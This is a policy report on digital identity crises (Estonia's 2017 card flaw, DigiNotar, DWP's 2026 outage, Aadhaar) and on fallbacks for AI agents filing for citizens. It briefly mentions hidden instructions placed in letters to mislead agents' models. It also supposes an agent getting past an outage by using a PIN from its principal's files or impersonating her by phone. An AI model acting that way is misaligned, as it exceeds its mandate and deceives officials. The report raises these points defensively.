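Demand is heaviest in the first week because people who depend on their cards try to renew them immediately, while some others never use theirs online. If 200,000 people had needed their cards every day and all tried to renew them on 3 November, the last would have waited three weeks at the average rate of 9,400 renewals a day. A state planning for such a crisis should therefore size its update system for demand in the first few days, and decide in advance whether doctors and court staff go first.

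Mobile-ID did not have the flaw and kept working. It gained 26,000 users during the crisis and reached 160,000, or about one resident in eight. That helped, but most people with a suspended card had no second credential, and many services accepted only the card. Cybernetica recommended that the country promote several alternatives and depend less on any one. People also have to enrol before a crisis, especially if enrolling online requires the credential that might fail.

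RIA credits the quick recovery to remote updates and to suspending certificates rather than revoking them. Holders of suspended certificates could fix their cards at home, whereas after a revocation a state may have to check each person's identity again. But if the update server had relied on the weak key alone, an attacker who had calculated that key could have renewed the victim's certificate. Chip cards normally hold separate keys that the issuer uses to authorise changes, and updates should rely on those instead.

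### Signatures and mandates made with a weak key

The crisis did not invalidate the contracts that Estonians had signed with the affected cards. Timestamps proved that people had signed them before information about the flaw became available. An attacker who calculated a key in 2018 could forge a signature but could not get a timestamp from 2016.

Timestamps are less useful as evidence for documents signed between the warning and the suspension, because they show when someone used the key but not whether that person was its owner. People trusted those signatures because the attack was expensive and few people could have carried it out. Anyone with a lot at stake could sign the document again with a new key.

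Agents would add a problem that Estonia did not have in 2017. If a similar flaw appeared today, an attacker could use Maria's key to log in and grant a mandate to the attacker's own agent. Suspending her card would prevent further logins, but the agent could keep acting for her because it would still be listed in the register and have a sound credential. When Maria renews her card, the register should therefore show her every mandate granted with the old key since the flaw appeared, and suspend those from the riskiest period until she confirms them. In Estonia's case, that period would have been at least the 65 days of waiting.

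### The same chip in Spain and Slovakia

The flaw affected at least a billion chips worldwide. RIA lists ten other places, including Spain and Slovakia, whose identity documents contained the affected chips. It reports that other countries revoked the affected certificates instead of suspending them.

Spain's police switched off the certificates on cards issued since April 2015, and holders later renewed them at police stations. Slovakia cancelled its affected signing certificates at the end of October 2017 and issued new ones with 3,072-bit RSA keys. The published attack could not break keys of that length in practice, but Estonia's chip could not support them.

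Revocation was easier for Spain because far fewer people used the card online, and those who dealt with the state electronically often had another login. Estonia had better tools for renewing cards but relied on the cards more. The two countries probably responded differently more because of how much they used their cards than because of how cautious they were, so another state can't simply copy either response.

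### The break-in at DigiNotar

DigiNotar, a Dutch company, issued certificates to websites, notaries and government offices. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reports the security company Fox-IT's investigation of a break-in at DigiNotar. An intruder entered the network on 17 June 2011, reached the certificate-issuing servers on 1 July and created the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it knew about, but did not tell the government.

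It had missed at least one certificate, which an attacker could use to pose as Google and intercept the traffic of about 300,000 users, nearly all of them in Iran. One of those users reported a browser warning on a Google forum on 27 August, and the German government's computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart two days later.

Estonian officials could tell which cards had the flaw, but nobody could tell which of DigiNotar's certificates were false. The intruder had controlled all eight issuing servers and altered the logs, which the company kept on those same servers. Investigators found 531 false certificates but could not rule out more, and a false certificate could have the same serial number and dates as a genuine one. The only safe course was to stop trusting anything the affected servers had issued.

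#### Why the Dutch government did not revoke everything

*Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis*, the official inquiry by the justice inspectorate (Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie), follows the response day by day. At first DigiNotar assured officials that the break-in had not affected its government certificates. On Friday 2 September, Fox-IT told officials it could not rule out that those certificates had been affected. That night ministers withdrew their trust in the company, and the state took over its operations.

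The government kept many of the certificates working anyway. Two ministers wrote to parliament on 5 September that ending them abruptly would probably have seriously disrupted traffic between machines (Tweede Kamer, *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)*, 2011). When a browser rejects a certificate, the user sees a warning and can telephone the office instead, but a server usually just drops the connection, and the next step in the process never happens. DigiNotar had issued tens of thousands of certificates, and officials expected trouble with tax payments, court summonses, population register lookups, benefit agencies and the police.

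The timing also depended on Microsoft, which planned to release an update on Tuesday 6 September that would make Windows reject all DigiNotar certificates. The Dutch government asked for a delay. Microsoft hesitated, partly because it did not want to look slower than other companies that were blocking the certificates, but on Monday morning it agreed to wait a week. Until then, Dutch users could choose whether to install the update. Had Microsoft refused, an American company's release schedule would have determined when Dutch government systems could no longer communicate with each other.

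The delay also meant that, for another week, Dutch computers without the update would accept certificates that the government had declared untrustworthy. On the Sunday, officials discussed what to tell the public. If they said the certificates were safe and Microsoft then blocked them, people would lose trust in the government, but calling them unsafe might itself cause the disruption.

#### How long replacement took

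The crisis team let each organisation find its own new issuer. It feared that central control would create an enormous bureaucracy and involve it in disputes over who should go first. The other issuers served customers in the order they applied. DigiD, the national login, was safe for existing users by 6 September. On 8 September, however, lawyers still had about 13,000 certificates to replace, and the government was sending seven teams of specialists to help municipalities. On 12 September, the day before the automatic update, about 29% of the smaller municipalities were not ready. The tax authority and several other bodies manually blocked the update to gain time.

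In a later letter to parliament, justice minister Opstelten (2011) said he expected the land registry, notaries and bailiffs to have their digital processes in order by 1 November, 60 days after the government withdrew its trust. Replacing every certificate took months, according to the trade magazine Computable's summary of the Dutch Safety Board's findings.

The inspectorate examined how officials acted once they knew about the break-in, and judged that the crisis organisation had worked effectively. The Safety Board was more critical, but it examined how well public bodies had protected digital communication beforehand. It found that they had never considered that an issuer might become untrustworthy. The success of the response also depended a good deal on improvisation. The advisory team in the official crisis plan lacked the technical knowledge to work out what might fail, so a small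 group outside the plan did much of its work.

Officials also had to ask organisations which DigiNotar certificates they held and what they used them for. A dependency map drawn up before the crisis would have given them this information. A map for agents would need to include the certificates of the gateways and registers they use, because no employee is watching for a dropped connection when an agent files at 23:50.

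### When stopping costs too much

Being able to revoke a credential gives little protection if doing so would cause too much disruption, because an attacker can exploit the credential until officials find a substitute.

A benefits office would face the same choice as Estonia and the Netherlands if it found that an agent product was filing some applications wrongly. Let f be the share of applications that the product gets wrong, w the harm of a wrong application measured in days of delay, and s the share of its users who have no other way to apply. Stopping the product for a day does less harm than leaving it running if:

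f × w > s

Suppose a wrong application does as much harm as a 20-day delay. If none of the product's users can apply another way (s = 1), the office should stop the product only when it gets more than one application in 20 wrong. If 95% of them can switch (s = 0.05), the office can stop it when it gets more than one in 400 wrong. Having an alternative therefore lets the office act on a much smaller fault.

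The office won't know f exactly on the first day, and a day's delay does far more harm near a deadline. But it can estimate s in advance by counting how many users have a second credential, a second agent or a counter they can reach. If s is high, the office will probably hesitate when it needs to stop something.

The comparison also depends on how quickly a substitute is available. Estonia had one within two months because the chip in its ID cards already contained a second type of cryptography. Without it, Estonia would have had to either accept weak cards for at least a year or leave most of the country without a login.

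### Faults that agents share

Agents built on the same model can share a fault, as Estonia's cards did. Their users did not cause the fault, and most cannot repair it. The company that built the model may know about the fault long before the government does, as Infineon did. A government can require agent providers to report serious faults as a condition of access, and can open a channel for outside researchers to report them, since such researchers gave Estonia its only useful warning.

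To stop the agents that share a fault, a service has to know which ones they are. Estonia could identify the affected cards by type and date of issue. A service that records only each agent's identifying code cannot single out the faulty agents, so it would have to stop every agent or none. It should record the product and model version behind each request, because the fault may be in either.

| What is faulty | Who is affected | What the service can stop | What can replace it |
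|---|---|---|---|
| One agent's secret key | One principal | That key | A new key |
| An agent product | All users of the product | The faulty versions | An earlier version or another product |
| A model version | Users of every product built on it | Requests from that version | An earlier version or a second model the provider has tested |
| A type of signature | Everyone who relies on it, including people with cards | Nothing, until a substitute is ready | Another type of signature |

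Flaws in an agent are harder to detect than the flaw in the chip. The chip's shortcut left a pattern in N, so anyone could test a public key and learn for certain whether a card was affected. No such test exists for an agent, which may handle a thousand applications correctly and fail on the next because of an unusual letter.

Estonia could reasonably wait because the chip flaw did no harm until someone spent about $1,000 attacking a particular card. A faulty agent can harm its users without any attacker, and an attacker can put the same hidden instruction in thousands of letters to mislead the model at almost no extra cost. A service that uses an agent therefore has less time to decide what to do.

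Repair may be much quicker for AI models than for identity cards. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can switch all users back to an earlier version within minutes, without anyone needing a card reader. This works only if the provider has kept the earlier version and the service still accepts it. If people run a copy of the model on their own computers, the provider may not be able to change it, and the service has to refuse requests from that version.

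Switching to another supplier's AI model is also a less reliable way to remove a fault than switching to elliptic-curve keys was. The flaw was in Infineon's RSA software, so there was no reason to expect it in elliptic-curve keys. Language models from different companies may make the same mistake because they may have learned from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrong on one test set, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

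Timestamps are less useful for dealing with an AI agent's errors than they were for the Estonian flaw, which did not affect genuine contracts. If an agent has misread an application question for a month, its signatures and timestamps are all valid, but the applications may be wrong, and someone has to find and correct them.

#### Replacing the agents' keys

Suppose a company keeps the secret keys of 100,000 agents on its servers and an intruder copies them. The company can generate 100,000 new keys in minutes. But Maria's mandate names her agent's old public key, so she would have to sign a new mandate. If each of the company's customers has three mandates, the country needs 300,000 signatures from people who may be asleep, abroad or unaware of the problem. At the pace of Estonia's card renewals, collecting them would take about a month.

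The register could let the company substitute the new keys. That would be much faster, but an intruder who controlled the company's servers could then substitute keys too. It would be safer to name two keys in the original mandate. The agent uses the first for daily work. The company keeps the second offline, and the register accepts it only after the first has been withdrawn. Maria approves both when she signs, so her agent can return to work without asking her again.

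The spare key protects against more kinds of failure if it uses a different type of cryptography from the main key, because it would then survive a flaw in the main key's cryptography as well as a theft from the server. The receiving services must already be able to check both types, or they won't be able to accept the spare when it is needed.

### Weaknesses in cryptography now in use

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and report that the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards institute. Those standards use different mathematics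 and are meant to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography.

The statement does not name any algorithms or estimate the cost of an attack. After consulting the US government about what to disclose, the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that the British agency considered the discovery valid and relevant to algorithms now in use. In *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, Ma (2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised organisations to assume that anything based on RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. Bloomingbit (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a common form of RSA. The two accounts are compatible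 because Prince was recommending a precaution, and a weakness can be far from enough to break an algorithm.

A government therefore can't tell whether its own cards are affected. For Estonia, a serious weakness in elliptic curves would be worse than the 2017 flaw. The cards and Mobile-ID both now use elliptic curves, so one discovery could affect both. Smart-ID uses a form of RSA, which gives the country some variety, but a large enough quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic curves.

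#### The move to post-quantum keys

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency called for an immediate transition to post-quantum cryptography in national security systems. The same day, Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies backed the government's wider call to all organisations in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the migration of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027.

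National identity systems were further behind. In June 2025 a group of cybersecurity authorities from EU governments published a roadmap that asked every member state to begin the transition to post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2026 and finish it for high-risk uses by the end of 2030. At the end of 2025 most of the work on identity cards was still preparation. Chipmakers had certified chips that could run the new algorithms, but the cards people carried generally used RSA or elliptic curves.

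Replacing a country's credentials is harder than updating a company's servers because the country has to reach its cardholders. Estonia's chip already supported a second signature method in 2017, but many chips now in use have no post-quantum method to switch to, and adding one is hard because the new signatures are large. ML-DSA, one of NIST's new post-quantum standards, produces signatures of at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 96 for P-384.

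Ordinary renewal would be slow. If a country issued only post-quantum cards from January 2028 and let its existing five-year cards expire, the last would remain valid until the end of 2032. To replace a million cards within two years, it would have to hand out about 1,400 a day, including weekends. It would also have to update the services that check the new cards, as the Dutch had to do with their servers.

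The new methods may also have weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that the company's researchers had used an AI model to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected, and HAWK is not one of the standards that governments are adopting. But the result supports Cybernetica's advice after the card crisis to choose identity systems that can later switch to algorithms that do not exist yet.

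A government can prepare by requiring two valid signatures, one made with an old method and one with a new method, so that an attacker has to break both. During the transition, however, some services will still accept the old signature alone, so an attacker who can break the old method can leave out the new signature. The government has to set a date after which every service rejects the old signature by itself, and it can keep to that date only if nearly everyone has a new card by then.

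Old documents need protection before that date. A timestamp is usually a signed statement, so an attacker who could forge the timestamping service's signature could create a contract today and date it 2016. An archive can guard against this by adding a new timestamp, made with a post-quantum method, to each old document while the original timestamp is still trustworthy. The new timestamp protects the document even if someone later breaks the method its signer used.

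Agents can probably change keys sooner than people, since their keys are in software. But the benefits office checks a chain of signatures that begins with Maria's. If her card still uses a signature method that an attacker can break, the attacker can forge a mandate in her name for an agent with a secure post-quantum key. Agents that handle medical records or payments should therefore wait for their principals' new cards, or the register should confirm each new mandate with the principal through a separate channel.

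## Keeping public services running when digital identity is unavailable

Estonia had two months to prepare before it suspended its weak ID cards, but Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, had a few hours. The DWP detected an attack on its systems on the night of Thursday 26 November 2026, and by the next morning it had shut websites that millions of people use.

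### The attack on Britain's benefits department

On Friday morning DWP (2026) announced that it had taken some online services down as a precaution and that regular payments would go out as normal. A day later it confirmed that someone had deliberately tried to gain unauthorised access. ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026) reports that DWP had found no evidence that the attack had compromised personal details.

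Citizens Advice's *If you’ve been affected by the DWP cyber attack* lists nine benefits whose online systems may have been unavailable, including the State Pension, three disability benefits and Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026) reported that 8.4 million Universal Credit claimants could not open their online journals, where they report changes and read messages. About 2.5 million payments a day were due to continue.

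How much the outage mattered depended on what a person needed from the department that week.

| What the person needed | What happened during the outage |
|---|---|
| A regular payment | DWP paid it as normal, by its own account |
| To report self-employed earnings | The claimant visited a jobcentre or a case manager called |
| To claim Universal Credit | The claimant could apply later and ask DWP to backdate the claim |
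| To claim a disability benefit | The claimant had to telephone, and DWP could not backdate the claim |
| To report a death to several agencies at once | The family had to keep trying the website |

A written answer in UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) describes the arrangement for self-employed people. They have to report their income every month before DWP can calculate their payment, so even their regular payments depended on a working way to report it.

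Universal Credit came back online on 2 December, after six days. Peters (2026), in *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption*, reported that access might be intermittent at first. Carter (2026), in *Universal Credit Website Back Online*, reported that online identity checks for new claims were still down and staff had to check documents by phone or in person. Pensions and Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, were also still offline that day, according to Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*, a digest of news coverage.

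Officials have explained little about the cause. According to Semblen, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the speed and nature of the activity indicated the attackers had used AI tools. The government had not established whether another state was responsible. The websites went down because DWP switched them off under a rehearsed plan, so this kind of outage can happen even when a defence works.

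The evidence that payments continued comes mostly from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). Friday's payments are weak evidence because, according to staff who spoke to The Guardian, they would already have gone out earlier in the week. Payments in the following week are a better test, but when an MP asked how many payments had failed each day, DWP gave no figure and repeated that regular payments were unaffected. The minister in charge, Pat McFadden, had attributed any missed payments to other causes. DWP also told Parliament that it had not estimated the cost of the incident.

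### Why payments can outlast the website

Regular payments do not require anyone to log in. Once an office has approved a claim, its software can send the banks a list of accounts and amounts days ahead, even when the website is unavailable. DWP has not published how its systems fit together, but what stopped and what continued suggests that payments run separately from login.

The Legal Aid Agency, which pays lawyers in England and Wales to represent people who cannot afford a lawyer, had no such protection when attackers hit it in April 2025. The justice minister Sackman told the House of Commons that the attack targeted the online services providers use to log their work and get paid. Murray (2026), the minister for digital government, later reported that it impaired the digital processing of both applications and bills. Closing one website therefore cut off the online route for both legal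 aid applications and payments to providers.

Separation does not help someone who has only just lost a job, because the office has no earlier payment to repeat. Backdating preserves that person's entitlement but does not give them money for this week's rent. Peters reported that the department promised nobody would lose money because of something they could not do during the outage. That promise is hard to reconcile with the rule against backdating disability claims, so a claimant who never got through by phone would need proof that they had tried. Citizens Advice told people to write down when they had called and how long they had waited.

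Phone lines can also be closed or overloaded. The Universal Credit helpline is open Monday to Friday, so it was closed on the first weekend. From Monday the department added 600 staff to its lines. If each takes 15-minute calls for seven hours, together they can answer 16,800 calls a day. If only 1% of Universal Credit claimants call, these staff would need five days to answer all 84,000 calls.

An office can protect new claimants better by recording applications separately from deciding on them. A small independent service would record that an application arrived, give the applicant a dated receipt and perhaps trigger a modest advance. Checks that need other registers would wait. An office can also keep paying last month's amount to people whose new earnings it cannot collect, and settle the difference later. A claimant who was due €700 but received last month's €900 would owe €200, which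 would do her less harm than a month with no money.

### When the check fails for one person

When an outage affects millions, it makes the news and ministers suspend the penalties for missed deadlines, but someone whose fingerprint a machine wrongly rejects gets no such help because officials see no sign of a fault.

Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied such refusals in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020), a randomised trial in the Indian state of Jharkhand. The state supplies grain to private shops, which sell it to poor families at a very low price. Families used to show a ration card. Under the new rule, a family member also had to place a finger on a reader, which compared the print with the Aadhaar database. The check worked only if the family had linked its ration card to an Aadhaar number.

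The state let the researchers randomise the order in which areas adopted the machines. Of 132 sub-districts with about 15 million beneficiaries, 87 adopted them early and 45 served as a comparison. The researchers asked families how much grain they had received and compared the answers with the amount the government had supplied. They counted the difference as leakage.

The fingerprint check by itself did not reduce leakage. Dealers mostly cheated by giving real customers less than they were due, and a fingerprint shows that a customer came to the shop but not how much grain they took home. Collecting rations took slightly more time and money on average. Families that had not linked an Aadhaar number beforehand, about 23% of the total, received about 10% less.

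That loss averages only about 2% across all families, which a survey could easily miss. A government that moves a service to agents should therefore measure results separately for people who have not enrolled, whose records disagree, or who have failed the check before.

#### The reconciliation phase

In July 2017 the state began to use the machines' records to decide how much grain to send, a step known as reconciliation. Suppose a shop gets 1,000 kilograms a month and its machine records sales of 900. The shop should have 100 left, so the state sends only 900 the next month. But if the dealer has sold the missing 100 on the open market each month for ten months, the records show 1,000 kilograms in stock when the shop has none. The state then sends nothing, and the shop has no grain for its customers.

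Leakage fell sharply after reconciliation began, but families also received significantly less. The state suspended the policy within months. The evidence for these effects is weaker than that from the randomised phase because reconciliation began everywhere at about the same time. The policy still shows how acting on a correct calculation can harm the wrong people, since the state meant to recover grain from dealers but took some of it from their customers.

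#### The argument over strict checks

Supporters of strict checks can point out that reconciliation saved a lot of public grain and would have been impossible without the machines' records. The same three researchers had found much better results in a randomised trial covering 19 million people in Andhra Pradesh, another Indian state (*Building State Capacity*, 2016). Biometric smartcards for wages and pensions made wage payments faster and reduced leakage without reducing access, and most recipients preferred them.

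Andhra Pradesh kept paying people who had no smartcard, while Jharkhand generally required the fingerprint. The two programmes differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the fallback. It does show that a state can gain from biometric checks without refusing everyone who fails them. An office could serve a person whose fingerprint fails, record the exception, and investigate shops or clerks that report far too many exceptions.

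Retrying a failed identity check often doesn't help. Suppose a check wrongly rejects 2% of a million genuine claimants. If the errors are random, three attempts leave only 8 people without service (0.02³ × 1,000,000). But if the cause is worn fingerprints or a misspelt name, the same 20,000 people fail every time, and again next month. An agent that keeps retrying won't get them served, and the office's statistics will still show a 98% success rate.

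### Comparing fallbacks

A fallback is useful only if it avoids the part that failed, and it usually admits some fraud that the normal route would stop.

| Fallback | What it may share with the failed system | Fraud it admits |
|---|---|---|
| A second credential | The login service, certificate issuer and registers | Attackers can choose the weaker credential |
| Offline verification | The card and the issuer's signing key | Cards revoked since the last update still work |
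| A grace period | The records of who was entitled before the outage | People who have lost their entitlement keep receiving money |
| A staffed office | The registers that clerks consult | Impostors with forged papers or a convincing story |
| Paper | Almost nothing until staff enter it in the register | Forged signatures and repeat applications |

Mobile-ID gave some Estonians a second credential in 2017, but it would not have helped if the shared login service had failed. A state that adds a second credential in a hurry may also have to accept a weaker one. Civil Service World's *DWP 'stopped large attack' from organised crime during Universal Credit surge* reports that DWP let claimants use the older Government Gateway login during the pandemic because GOV.UK Verify could not cope. Claims peaked at 100,000 a day while up to a quarter of the staff were absent. DWP stopped at least one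 major fraud attempt in that period, but the article does not link it to the older login.

With offline verification, a clerk's device checks the issuer's signature on a credential without contacting the issuer. India offers a signed QR code that holds a person's details and photograph, and the clerk compares the photograph with the person. This requires neither a network connection nor a fingerprint reader. In Jharkhand, when a fingerprint check failed, the substitute was a one-time password sent to a registered phone. This method also needs a mobile signal and the Aadhaar system, so it often fails at the same time as the fingerprint check.

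Grace periods need hardly any technology. In 2020, when licensing offices closed for the pandemic, the European Union extended driving licences that expired between February and August by seven months. During a digital identity outage, a benefits office can likewise extend expired credentials and missed deadlines, provided the law lets someone declare the outage and set its start and end. A longer grace period costs more because more people lose their entitlement while the office keeps paying them.

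Staffed offices help people whose records are wrong, because a clerk can notice that two spellings of a name belong to the same person. They help little in an outage if the clerk must log in to the register that is down. Checking a plastic identity card by eye still works, as it did after the Daejeon fire.

Paper forms can be used during almost any outage, but staff have to enter them into the system later. If each form takes ten minutes to enter, 10,000 forms take about 1,670 hours, or about 240 working days for one clerk. Paper is therefore useful for recording the date someone applied, but it is a poor way to run a whole service.

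An office can decide how much risk to accept by comparing two mistakes. Let p be the share of applicants on the fallback route who are impostors, v the amount that each would take, and h the harm to a genuine applicant whom the office turns away. Paying is better than refusing if:

(1 − p) × h > p × v

If an emergency payment is €200 and 2% of applicants are impostors, the office should pay when going without the money would do a genuine applicant more than about €4 of harm. If 20% are impostors, the threshold rises to €50, but the harm to a hungry family would still exceed it. The threshold is much higher for large payments or medical records, because serving an impostor does more damage. Criminals will also look for the weaker route once it is public, so the office should cap each payment and close the route soon after the normal one returns.

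### Stopping, queuing or handing back

When a check fails, an AI agent can stop, queue the request and retry, or hand the task back to its principal. The right choice depends on whether the check gave a negative answer or no answer, so services should return different codes for "this mandate has ended" and "the register is unavailable". Many now return a general error for both.

| Result | What the agent should do |
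|---|---|
| The mandate has ended or does not cover the action | Stop and tell the principal |
| No answer, with time to spare | Queue the request and try again later |
| No answer, and the other routes will soon close | Hand back to the principal |
| The person's details do not match the record | Hand back, since another attempt will fail too |
| The connection broke after submission | Look up the application before sending it again |

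An agent that tries hard to finish its task may look for a way around the obstacle, such as using a PIN it finds in Maria's files or phoning the office and pretending to be her. The agent's software should rule this out in advance, because an outage gives the agent no new authority.

#### Maria's last day

Suppose Maria has kept her agent, and the mandate register stops answering at 10:00 on Monday 30 November. The online deadline is midnight, so an agent that looks only at the deadline would see 14 hours to spare. But the office's counter closes at 17:00. Maria may not read a message for three hours, she needs an hour and a half to travel and queue, and half an hour's margin is sensible. The agent should count back from the closing time of the fallback:

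latest time to hand back = 17:00 − 3 h − 1.5 h − 0.5 h = 12:00

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent saves the finished application and starts trying again |
| 12:00 | It sends Maria the draft, the reason for the failure and the counter's address, and keeps trying |
| 14:30 | Maria reads the message and leaves for the office |
| 16:00 | She hands in a printed copy and gets a dated receipt |
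| 21:00 | The register returns, and the agent's own copy reaches the office |

The office now has two applications. If the agent wrote the same reference number on both, the office can treat the later one as a copy. Without a shared number, staff might open two claims or suspect fraud. The message at noon also has to reach Maria without using the failed system, for example by text message rather than through a government mailbox that needs the same login.

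If the register had failed at 20:00, handing back would have achieved little because the counter was already closed. The independent receipt service would then be Maria's best protection. It could accept the application with the agent's signature and Maria's mandate attached, record the time, and postpone every check until the register was working again. An impostor could also apply this way, but would gain nothing because the office would not pay until it had made the checks.

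Sending a finished application to this service also relies on one component instead of six, which cuts the expected outage from 52 hours a year to about 9. The agent doesn't need its AI model for this step, because ordinary software can send a file the model prepared the day before. Agents should therefore finish applications early, even when the principal wants to file late.

If nothing accepts Maria's application before midnight, she will need to prove the outage prevented her from filing. Her agent's log is weak evidence, because an agent could invent it. The office should publish a signed record of when each system was down, which she could compare with the log.

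German law offers a model for handling missed deadlines. Under section 32 of the Administrative Procedure Act, someone who misses a statutory deadline through no fault of their own can ask the authority to restore it, normally within two weeks after the obstacle ends. But a representative's fault counts as the principal's. If a court treated an agent as a representative, Maria could lose her claim because the agent had waited until 23:50 or stopped trying too soon.

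#### Trying again without adding to the outage

If 100,000 agents each retry every ten seconds, a failing service gets 10,000 extra requests a second. Engineers usually make software wait longer after each failure. If the wait starts at ten seconds and doubles each time, each agent retries 8 times in the first hour instead of 360.

Agents that fail at the same moment will also retry at the same moment, so each should add a random delay. Spreading 100,000 attempts over ten minutes reduces them to about 167 a second. The wait after the eighth attempt is 43 minutes, so an agent that started at 22:50 could still be waiting when the service returned at 23:35 and miss the midnight deadline. A maximum wait of ten minutes would prevent this. The service can also send agents a retry time, with earlier times for those that have a deadline that day.

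### Agents and the staffed routes

When an online service fails and people turn to the telephone or the counter's email address, their agents may do the same. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) examines what happens when AI makes it easy to send requests to government. It defines flooding as an agent-caused surge in the number or complexity of requests that substantially strains a service. Its definition of agents includes ordinary chatbots with tools such as web search.

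A search for cases where AI may have changed demand for services covered 2,288 services in 12 countries. A case counted only if there was a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source that blamed AI. That left 84 potential cases in 11 jurisdictions, and officials blamed AI in 58.

In 87% of the cases, people used a language model to write text and then handled the rest themselves. The researchers found no clear evidence yet of agents flooding services by working through government websites on their own. Requests had become more complex in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%. Some German social courts attributed most of a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI, and some submissions there ran to more than 4,000 pages.

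The study cannot show how much of any surge AI caused. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and officials may blame AI for a backlog that has other causes. The study probably also missed many real cases because it required a public attribution to AI, which is especially unlikely when an agent fills in a structured form that looks the same as a person's. The strain so far has been moderate, so the study is better evidence that staffed services are exposed than that they are about to collapse.

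Governments responded in just over half of the cases. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, added obstacles such as fees or access limits in 14, and made small changes to the service in 13. Schmitz and colleagues expect obstacles to work and to be the quickest option, but warn that they deter poorer people and those with weaker digital skills. They recommend strong digital identity for the most exposed services, partly because identifying applicants lets an office limit how often each person applies.

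That remedy is unavailable during an identity outage, just when more people turn to staff. An office could count applications by personal code instead, but these codes are public in Estonia, so an attacker could send several forms under Maria's code and use up her limit. Unverified applications should therefore never count against her limit. The office can hold them together and sort them out once it can check who sent them.

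AI agents could also overload telephone lines, because software can already speak on the phone and wait on hold all day at almost no cost. Suppose 100 clerks together answer 400 calls an hour, and 2,000 people and 8,000 agents call at once. The last caller would wait 25 hours. People would give up long before then, so the line meant for people without a working agent would mostly serve agents.

Requiring a visit would keep software out, but it would also exclude people who are ill, live far away or care for a small child. An office could instead take a short message from each caller and ring back once per household, on the number it already holds. It would need a recent copy of those numbers outside the failed system. Agents should have a separate queue that accepts structured applications, so that they have no reason to call. Even with both measures, the office would need spare staff, and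 it should still allow visits for people whose number is out of date.

### The minimum viable state

No government can afford a fallback of this kind for every service. Under the Estonian idea of a minimum viable state, a government decides beforehand which functions must continue when most systems have failed, and at what reduced level. It can start from the list of essential functions that Raieste and colleagues recommend, but the harder political step is deciding what to leave off that list.

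A benefits office might, at minimum, repeat last month's payments, record and date new applications, and make small emergency payments. Appeals, changes of address and new applications for less urgent benefits could wait a week. Each function that cannot wait needs its own login, data and staff that work without the normal systems. Estonia keeps copies of important registers in a data centre in Luxembourg, but if nobody can prove who they are, officials cannot safely change an entry or give it to the person it describes.

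The approach can also be used to calculate how many people an office must keep after it delegates work to agents. Suppose 10,000 applications arrive a day, software processes 9,000, and 50 clerks process the rest at 20 each. If the software stops, the office would need 500 clerks to process everything. If the minimum covers only the urgent fifth, or 2,000 applications, it would need 100. A realistic reserve would then be 50 more people who know the work and could leave other duties within a day. Without a list of urgent cases, the office would need ten times its staff to avoid a growing backlog.

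A short list can still leave out people with unusual needs. A national planner might overlook the service for reporting a death, which DWP's outage also disrupted. A family that cannot use it may have to notify every agency separately while grieving. This harm will not show up in usage figures, because few people need the service on any given day. Planners should ask what a week's delay does to each person who needs a service, as well as how many people use it.

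#### The duty to keep another route

Several legal systems protect people who can't or won't use a digital route. The EU's 2024 amendment to eIDAS makes the new identity wallet voluntary and requires that people can still access public services with other existing means of identification. In June 2022 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, ruled that the government could require online applications for certain residence permits only if it helped foreigners who had difficulty applying and gave them another way to apply when that help was not enough. India's Supreme Court upheld the use of Aadhaar for welfare in 2018, but the majority held that nobody entitled to a benefit should lose it because authentication had failed.

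These rules protect people who cannot use a working system, but they do much less when the system is down. The EU rule would allow a second digital login that depends on the same registers as the first, and a French prefecture could satisfy the court with a counter whose clerks type the application into the same website that applicants use. To cover an outage, the law would have to require offices to be able to accept and date applications while their shared digital systems are unavailable, and to keep the original date even if they take weeks to enter the application.

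## Restoring systems and correcting wrong or lost actions

Fallbacks keep payments and receipts going for a while, but staff eventually have to restart the normal systems and enter everything that happened during the outage. Indonesia and Ukraine both had to do this after attacks in 2024. Indonesia had no copy of most of its data. Ukraine took a month even though it had day-old copies of its registers.

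### Indonesia's data centre

On 20 June 2024, attackers hit Indonesia's temporary national data centre in Surabaya with ransomware. The attack disrupted the databases of at least 282 central and regional institutions, according to The Jakarta Post's *Communications minister faces tough questioning at House following cyberattack* (2024). The attackers demanded $8 million, which the government refused to pay.

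Agencies had been free to decide whether to keep backups. Tanamal and Sekar (2024), in *Public urge immediate data recovery after ransomware attack*, reported that 98% of the affected data had none. On 26 June a deputy minister announced that the government had recovered the data of 44 institutions with relatively good backups (da Costa, 2024). By the next evening only five agencies could use their databases again, presumably because the copies still needed machines to run on, as they had after the Daejeon fire.

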